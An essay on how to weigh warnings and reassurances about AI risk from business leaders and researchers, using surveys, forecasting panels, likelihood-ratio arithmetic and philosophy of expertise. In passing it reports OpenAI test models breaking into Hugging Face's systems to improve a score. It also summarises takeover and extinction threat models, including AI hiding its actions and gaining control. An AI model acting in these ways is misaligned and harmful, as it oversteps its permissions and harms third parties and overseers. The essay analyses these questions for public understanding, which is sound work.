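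Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wang and Soni, who had reviewed an earlier version of the filing, found that its risk section was about twice as long as the one in SpaceX's prospectus, although SpaceX also owns an AI company. Listing everything that could go wrong helps protect a company from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't statements against Anthropic's interest. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that worst-case language is typical of such filings and helps with potential liabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*.

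thezvi read the same document and complained of the reverse, that Anthropic played the danger down and wrote about existential risk only briefly. Both readings can be right. Leaving out a risk could expose the company to a lawsuit, while saying how likely it is could frighten buyers, so the cheapest course is to mention every danger and give no probabilities.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of a paragraph about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The changes between versions are more informative than the warnings.

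| Filed in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration |
| November 10 | It had reached the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

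The admission added on November 2 is embarrassing, it concerns a past event, and Anthropic's own staff could contradict it if it were false. Lawyers may well have asked for it, since a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, but an executive would still have little reason to invent it.

The November 10 announcement is a real forecast, made where a false statement could be costly. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, and lets the company count a doubling it expects but hasn't observed. Investors had reason to take the announcement seriously, but they couldn't check it because Anthropic had kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report. Zinner also points out that the company didn't name the models it had in mind, or say how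 much acceleration it expected from them or when. Without a date, buyers will have trouble showing later that the forecast was wrong.

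## Warnings and reassurances about danger

Claims about danger are hard to score even when they come with a date, because the absence of a catastrophe refutes only someone who was certain there would be one. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe by 2029 a 10% chance may be exactly right even if none happens, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. By contrast, someone who says that AI will match people by 2029 is wrong if it doesn't.

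### What a quiet period shows

Suppose a worried forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance over the next three years and a calm one gives it 0.1%. The worried forecaster therefore expects three quiet years with 90% probability, and the calm one with 99.9%. If nothing happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the calm forecaster is only

0.999 / 0.90 = 1.11.

A listener who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should now favour the calm one by 53% to 47%. At that rate, the calm forecaster would become ten times as credible after about 22 quiet three-year periods, or 66 years. A single missed date for AGI is much stronger evidence. If one person gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 10%, its failure to arrive favours the doubter by a factor of 4.5 (0.90 / 0.20).

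A warning can also change the outcome. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect them to do that. Suppose that careful development would cut the risk to 10%, and that there is a 75% chance of people being careful. The overall risk is then

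0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

If people act on the warning and nothing happens, the result will look the same as if the danger had never existed.

Forecasting tournaments handle questions about existential risk badly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) blamed slow feedback and the difficulty of finding short-run events that can stand in for long-run outcomes. Asking about smaller disasters, as LEAP did with its expert panel in May and June 2026, is a partial remedy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies an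 overall chance of about 16% by then. Scorers will be able to check that forecast fairly soon, although an accident that kills 50 people is a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

The same panel considered catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, but at 2% if it is slow. People may therefore disagree about the danger because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

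### Track records in both directions

Listeners often judge a warning by the speaker's other predictions. In September 2026 the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who sees a 10% to 20% chance of disaster from AI. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called such people's track record "literally horrible". By contrast, Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures to podcast listeners, called Christiano one of the most calibrated people he had ever met.

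The 2022 forecasting tournament is the best available test of both appeals. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants did not consistently see more or less danger than the least accurate.

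Musk's missed dates for cars and AGI are therefore weak evidence against his warnings, and Huang's good forecast about AI passing tests is weak evidence for his reassurances. The experts who did better on the tournament's AI questions don't gain much authority about extinction either.

The finding doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging danger. Only four of the 38 questions were about AI test scores, which is too few to measure a person's skill precisely, so the tournament could have missed a modest connection. The participants were also specialists or proven forecasters, so the tournament can't show whether a habitually careless person's warnings deserve as much weight as theirs. The institute will look for a connection again when the questions about 2030 have answers.

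### Which field the question belongs to

The usual case for catastrophic risk from AI has about six steps, which draw on different fields, so only part of the question falls within AI research. Rodney Brooks's objection that the people who warn about AI don't work in it assumes that the whole question does.

| Step in the argument | Fields with the relevant knowledge |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people at most tasks | Machine learning, and economics for the supply of money and chips |
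| Training gives AI aims that its makers didn't want | Machine learning |
| Companies keep building and using it despite signs of trouble | Economics and politics |
| It gains control of computers, weapons, factories or people | Computer security, biology, and military and nuclear expertise |
| Governments and companies fail to stop it in time | Politics and security |
| The harm is bad enough to justify giving up some of AI's benefits | Ethics, and the sciences that predict the damage |

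Suppose a researcher gives the top two steps an 80% chance each, which makes the chance of both 64%. If the next three steps each have a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.64 × 0.5³ = 8%. If those three have a 20% chance each, it is 0.64 × 0.2³ = 0.5%. Two people who agree completely about machine learning can therefore give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of about 16.

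In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argued that catastrophes involve long chains of causes and that understanding one link doesn't mean understanding the chain. He thinks AI researchers routinely overlook this. American air-crash investigators send teams from many specialities for that reason. Cantrill accuses Hinton of what Ballantyne would call trespassing. Cantrill's best example is Hinton's failed 2016 forecast about radiologists, which Hinton made without asking what they do besides reading scans.

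Cantrill recommends a study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which asked how AI could kill every human. Its three researchers didn't want to predict AI's abilities, so they left out AI experts and consulted 11 RAND experts in other fields, including six on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

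- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if AI launched every warhead.
- **Disease** was a plausible threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, but AI could spread a combination of germs with nearly 100% lethality. It would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

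To cause extinction, an AI would also need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps by accident. Cantrill cites the study as reassurance, but it concluded both that extinction would be very hard to cause and that the possibility is "not absurd" to consider.

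The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had already taken control would not need exotic technology. It could order some people to kill others and take as long as it needed. That is a fair answer to RAND's doubts about the final stage, but it assumes that AI has already taken control, which is the step sceptics find hardest to believe. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, whether or not anyone dies. He says a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the American military.

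Separating the steps can also understate what AI researchers know. Christiano argues that sufficiently capable AI would have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion and weapons. If so, the later steps depend on the first, and a biologist who assumes that an attacker has only human abilities will underestimate the danger. Two specialists can also describe the same event differently, and both may be right. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Christiano saw AI treating other people's property as a means to a better score, while Cantrill saw an ordinary containment failure of a kind that security engineers know how to prevent.

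Business leaders know most about the third step. A chief executive can judge better than a biologist whether companies would delay a profitable product because of a worrying test result.

### What researchers say about the risk

Even AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

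The best-known figures for researchers as a group come from the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace and her colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents judged | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
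| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high figures. The answers are also inconsistent, since the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which the wording of a question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing example odds for unlikely events.

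Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and critics suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation did not mention risk and that people who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion, but it also means that many of these figures came from people with little basis for them.

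Field ran a survey to find out why people disagreed. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, agreed that its makers could always turn it off, and thought the risks were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements.

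Many of the experts did not know the arguments about AI risk. About 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas, but Field's data can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme. Still, a business leader who has read the literature on AI risk may know the arguments better than many people who publish on machine learning.

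For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London rejected asking for probabilities and instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, and a separate category, keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, made up 4.0%. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

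O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted the thousands of written answers, says the value of these views does not lie in their "predictive power". Grace replies that every policy on AI is already a bet on the future, so the guesses of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The inconsistent answers to Grace's survey support the critics' doubts about the exact figures, but the survey does show that the worry is common among researchers, which Alexander's list of eminent names could not show.

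The two surveys' results are compatible. A researcher can see a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here. The 3.4% is a share of researchers, not a probability, so a business leader who cites it to show that extinction is unlikely is misreading it. Both surveys predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

O'Donovan and colleagues mention a sociological prediction that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. Chief executives are often one step away, so they may sound surer than their own researchers whether they warn or reassure. The survey only weakly supports this, because researchers can hold different views without each being uncertain.

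A newer study, from late 2025, produced much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed over three rounds gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap, and some, such as inequality, would cause harm gradually. Even so, the contrast with LEAP's 16% for a single large event by 2031 shows how much experts' estimates depend on what they are judging.

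### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Christiano began his first lecture, in Toronto on November 9, 2026, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. The following evening he spoke of six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

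Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. He told the Toronto audience that there was no mathematical model or set of similar past events from which to calculate a number. By "high" he may have meant the same 15%, or he may have become more worried. Infobae also reports that over those two months his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress rose from 50% to about two thirds. If a loss of control required such an acceleration and nothing else had changed, his 15% would have become about 20%.

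Christiano has the most authority on the early steps of the argument. He has spent years trying to make AI do what people want, and he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, on which AI's success rate had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He is closer to an informed outsider on how governments would respond to an AI attack. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

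Hinton found the lectures frightening. He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and now Christiano was saying 18 months. "And that's terrifying," Hinton said in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), two days before he was due to brief European Union leaders in Dublin. Hinton was reacting to Christiano's evidence, so the two men's warnings are not independent.

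Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is also less precise than it looks. Scribner describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Freedom Bunker as the chance that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity. In February 2024 he suggested a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years. He told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". A researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can be sincere and well informed but still imprecise.

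### Why Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

People who deferred to researchers would have received opposite advice at different times. When asked in 2018 about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Yoshua Bengio, who won that year's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said he was not concerned, although he thought it was fine for some people to study the question. According to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, he called their scenarios "not realistic" and incompatible with how people were then building AI.

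In March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% that year. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled that AI's mastery of language was "completely unexpected" for him and many others. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, probably from more computing power, training and data rather than any new design principle.

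Bengio had expected the methods of 2018 to fall well short of human ability, but they took AI much further than he thought they would. He had mainly misjudged the speed of progress in his own field, and this led him to dismiss a risk. He carefully limited his 2018 statement to current science "as I can foresee it", but a listener would have taken it as reassurance.

Whether Musk and Hawking deserve credit for worrying about AI as early as 2014 depends on their reasons. Musk gave some of his in October 2014, when he worried about a self-improving machine with goals harmful to humanity (quoted in Geier (2014), *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). Two months earlier, he had recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about such machines, in a tweet that Emerj reproduces.

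These reasons support the conditional claim that if someone builds a machine much smarter than people and gives it the wrong goals, people may be unable to correct the mistake. Understanding that claim requires careful thought more than a record in machine learning. Stuart Russell, who has such a record, made much the same argument. Musk had good reason to take the argument seriously, though he had largely borrowed it.

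He had much weaker grounds for thinking that such machines were near, so he was partly lucky on timing. He cited what he had seen of DeepMind, but researchers who knew the technology far better disagreed with him, and he did not publicly identify large language models as the route.

Bengio's later reasoning supports one part of the early warnings. He wrote in 2023 that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty. By that standard, it was reasonable to ask in 2014 for more research on controlling AI, even if human-level AI seemed remote. In 2018 Bengio accepted such research but wasn't concerned himself.

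Hinton's change of mind doesn't settle whether the danger is real. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, called the problem of aligning AI with human aims "ridiculously overblown" in March 2023. That May, Bengio said that if experts disagree, "it means we don't know". Musk's view has gained distinguished supporters, but their agreement doesn't confirm his forecast, and the catastrophe he feared has not happened.

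### Musk's warning of 2014

In mid-November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." The comment soon disappeared from the site, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The fuller text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* (2014) shows that he excluded narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and added that he was not "crying wolf about something I don't understand".

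His outer deadline was November 2024. The result depends on what he meant.

| Meaning of "something seriously dangerous" | Result by November 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control for good, or kills people on a huge scale | Did not happen |
| General-purpose AI causes one event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Did not happen; LEAP's forecasters still treated it as a future event in 2026 |
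| AI acts on its own against outsiders' interests and does some harm | Clear cases came in 2026, after the deadline |
| There is a *risk* of something serious | Impossible to check |

Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, came about 20 months too late to fit Musk's warning. Christiano takes the break-in very seriously, but he said in October that it and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. On any ordinary reading, then, Musk's warning was wrong about the timeline. That doesn't disprove its claim about risk, because a serious event could have been fairly likely by 2024 and still not have happened.

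Musk may still prove more accurate than most researchers about the danger, as he may about the date of AGI. But governments that had prepared for a disaster by 2019 or 2024 would have prepared too early, and some of their measures would have been poorly suited to the AI of that time.

### Judging reassurances the same way

In the Klein interview, Huang complained that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science", and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Both statements are fair. Huang has also insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. That would undermine Huang's near-zero estimate as much as Hinton's 10%.

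Hinton and Huang contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because Hinton's usual figure has no deadline and Huang's covers only the years to 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, so Huang's claim about extinction is close to the panel's view. But the panel's figure for 2100 under rapid progress is 10%, and Huang's confidence about the next four years is not evidence against that longer-term estimate.

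Someone who says every year that AI won't cause a catastrophe will have a perfect record until one happens, so three quiet years should change a listener's beliefs only slightly. People who warn of danger also have an unfair advantage, because they can treat any incident, however small, as a sign of worse to come. Tye Brady of Amazon made a riskier claim in 2017 when he said that people would *always* be in charge of their technology, since a single lasting loss of control would prove him wrong.

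Huang's strongest argument was about jobs. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that Hinton has admitted he gave too much weight to image analysis when he predicted the end of radiologists. That mistake is a good reason to distrust Hinton's forecasts about employment, but knowing more about hospitals would not have helped him answer the separate question of whether AI systems will resist human control.

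Huang also told Klein that laboratories which can't control their models shouldn't ship them, and he supported outside auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). This is more useful than a bare assurance because an auditor could examine whether a laboratory can control its models. But it assumes that a model becomes dangerous only once a company releases it. Models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, and at least one of them was unreleased.

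## How to weigh a business leader's claim against researchers' views

Hinton and Huang disagree about a danger that most of their listeners can't assess. Goldman, the philosopher who defined expertise by knowledge, also asked how someone who knows nothing about a field can reasonably trust one of its supposed experts more than another. He proposed five kinds of evidence that a listener can use without settling the disputed question.

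### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | For a business leader | For a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments offered | Interviews and essays, seldom with an informed opponent present | Papers and published replies, often too technical for outsiders |
| Agreement among other experts | Surveys and expert panels, if they asked about the same event | The same surveys and panels |
| Appraisals and credentials | Business success, which certifies something else | Degrees, citations and prizes for research, not for forecasting |
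| Interests and biases | Shareholdings and company filings, often public | Employer, shares and grants, sometimes harder to find |
| Track record | Some dated predictions, rarely with probabilities | Few dated predictions, since surveys usually report group answers |

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But when two experts disagree, outsiders can sometimes see that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence that the first knows more, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. Chief executives get a lot of that practice, and most of their interviewers don't know the research well enough to object. A written exchange with a critic would be better evidence of what an executive knows than a podcast interview.

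Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered what its members consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers found the holder competent in that field. No university certifies anyone as competent to predict when AGI will arrive, so a researcher's credentials support the technical part of a forecast much better than they support the predicted year.

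For most business leaders, the easiest evidence to find is their financial interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted results, because companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs. A whole field can also share a bias. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate their results, and an outsider won't notice this by asking their colleagues for a second opinion.

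Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only someone with an astronomer's knowledge could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Non-experts can eventually check AI forecasts in the same way, if the speaker has set a standard everyone can recognise. Without one, people may disagree about whether a forecast has come true, as they disagreed about Huang's claim to have achieved AGI.

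### The objection that these tests need an expert

Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that outsiders can't apply these tests well because the tests require expertise they lack. For example, agreement among experts is weak evidence if they merely copy one another. But scientists constantly rely on one another for good reasons, and how much they should do so varies by field, so only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

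The other tests have similar problems. People who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, just as scientists accuse them of taking industry money. Deniers can also cite eminent allies such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Even a track record can be hard to interpret. Levy observes that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing.

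Levy accepts that people often reach the truth by using Goldman's tests, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the people those universities employ and honour, while someone who trusts other sources will check credentials and funding just as carefully and end up believing different people. If an admirer of Musk hears that most researchers expect AGI much later than Musk does, the admirer can reply that researchers copy one another and have careers to protect. The tests provide no neutral way to check whether this is true.

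The objection is strong against judging experts by agreement or interests, but weaker against judging them by dated forecasts of things anyone can see. Levy replies that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That is plausible for an old dispute like the one over climate change. But many AI forecasts have only recently reached their deadlines, and others will in the next few years, so readers are still getting new evidence.

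Levy would rather improve institutions than coach individuals. When buyers could no longer know sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed ways of vouching for quality, and he thinks we urgently need something similar for knowledge. Organisations that collect AI forecasts and publish how accurate they were do a little of this, although readers still have to trust them to write fair questions.

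Outsiders can still follow a modest procedure.

1. Write down exactly what the speaker predicts, and by when.
2. Find the probability that a broad group of forecasters gives to the same event.
3. Ask how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false.
4. Count separate sources of evidence, not speakers.
5. Raise or lower the group's probability accordingly.

Two people who trust different sources will still get different answers, but each will have written down whom they trust and how much, so they can at least see where they disagree.

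### How far one statement should move a listener

The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a statement is if it is true and if it is false, turns the third step into a number. A listener multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener gives some AI capability a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) of arriving by a certain date. A speaker then says it will arrive by then. The table compares three speakers, with inputs invented for illustration.

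| Speaker | Says so if it is true | Says so if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the capability every year | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Speaks up three times as often when it is true | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Forecasts against his own interest | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

For the speaker with a ratio of 3, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%. The listener's estimate should not change at all when the announcement comes from the person who makes it every year, even in the year when he turns out to be right.

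A business leader might forecast against his own interest. For example, the head of an outsourcing company might say that AI could soon replace its staff, even though its shares would fall if customers believed him. He would usually keep quiet even if he expected this to happen, so the listener should pay attention when he says it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the head of an AI company who says that the capability won't arrive in time. If he is ten times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, a listener who gave the capability a 20% chance of arriving in time should lower that to about 2%.

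A speaker's silence is also evidence. The speaker with a ratio of 3 stays quiet 40% of the time if the capability is coming and 80% of the time if it isn't, so his silence has a ratio of 0.5 and should lower the listener's estimate from 20% to 11%. People who notice only announcements will grow increasingly overconfident that the capability is coming.

A listener who can't tell which of the table's two speakers a chief executive resembles can average the two speakers' figures. This gives a ratio of 80% / 60% = 1.33, which raises the estimate only from 20% to 25%. A claim that an unfamiliar executive risks nothing by making should therefore change the listener's estimate slightly at most.

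### Why ten executives are not ten witnesses

Similar claims from several executives should not be treated as independent evidence. If ten executives each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and reached their views independently, the combined ratio would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which should move the listener from 20% to above 99.99%. Similar statements by ten chief executives at a conference don't justify that much certainty.

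Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, they add nothing to his word, and Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. For two speakers, X and Y, who both assert some claim H, the combined ratio is

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H false)]

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. If Y agrees with X regardless of the truth, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement is worthless. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees only 40% of the time, as long as it is 40% whether H is true or false. The occasional quarrel between two executives therefore doesn't show that their agreement means anything.

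Most real cases are in between. Suppose one executive with a ratio of 3 has already raised the listener's estimate to 43%, and a second would agree with him 80% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. The second executive's agreement raises the estimate only to 50%, whereas a fully independent executive with a ratio of 3 would have raised it to 69%.

Executives can also be honest and think for themselves but still rely on the same evidence. If ten of them have read the same internal test results, their agreement can convince a listener that they are reporting the results correctly, but it doesn't make the results stronger evidence. If the listener starts with a 20% estimate that a capability is coming, and such results are three times as likely when it is, ten accurate reports of them should raise that estimate only to 43%. This limit applied to the forecasts that Altman,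 Hassabis and Amodei made in January 2025.

According to Goldman, a second person's agreement can add support to a claim if they have evidence of their own, or if they examined the first person's reasons and were ready to reject them. METR's staff examined the reasons in this way at Anthropic. They used the company's data, but they could have concluded that progress had not sped up, so their agreement added support.

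Researchers are not fully independent either, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. Statisticians can estimate how much this matters for an average. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of AGI. If it were 0.2 among the 339 experts on the LEAP panel, they would be worth about five independent forecasters. If it were 0.8 among ten heads of AI companies, they would be worth about 1.2. A large panel is therefore much less impressive than its size suggests, but still better than a small group of people who share most of their evidence.

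### When a minority should move the median

A median forecast has as many forecasts above it as below it. It is usually more accurate than one person's forecast because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose a capability will arrive in 2040, and three people predict 2032, 2041 and 2050. They miss by an average of more than six years, but their median misses by one. If the most sceptical had said 2150, the median would still be 2041. One of the three did as well as the median, but a listener couldn't have known in advance which one would.

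In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast was also clearly more accurate than a typical participant's. But taking the median cancels errors only when forecasters err in different directions. Most of the LEAP panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so the panel's median did too.

A median can also hide information that only a few people have. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the chance that AI will gain some capability. Ninety give answers spread evenly between 10% and 30%. The other ten have seen a strong result from an unreleased model and say 60%. The median of all 100 is about 21%, almost the same as if the ten had seen nothing. A listener with good reason to believe the result should estimate a chance well above 21%.

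Goldman agrees that the larger group isn't always more credible. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise outsiders to believe the creationists, because he assumes they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. A smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

An informed minority should move the median forecast when it can point to specific evidence that the majority hasn't seen or has ignored. Hassabis did this when he said that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem. An executive who only hints at astonishing things in the lab gives listeners nothing to examine. The evidence must also bear on the date in question, so an insider's seeing results a few months early is a poor reason to override a panel's forecast for 2040.

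### Whose forecasts reach the reader

Most people hear about AI forecasts from the news, and journalists don't quote a random sample of informed people. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a heavier reliance on industry at *The New York Times*, where 67% of the people quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology.

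Industry voices don't dominate AI coverage everywhere. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers they counted, 30.1% came from business and 29.8% from science. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, more than almost anyone else, but together they made up about 5% of the total.

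Academics quoted in the news are not always independent of the AI industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the specialists received none. The study found no significant relation between how often specialists were cited by other academics and how often they were mentioned in the news. Industry ties may not have made these people famous, since companies also like to hire academics who are already well known.

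Coverage of AI's leaders is even more concentrated. The media-monitoring firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and described the results in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Huang 13%. Amodei, who has a research record, received 4%.

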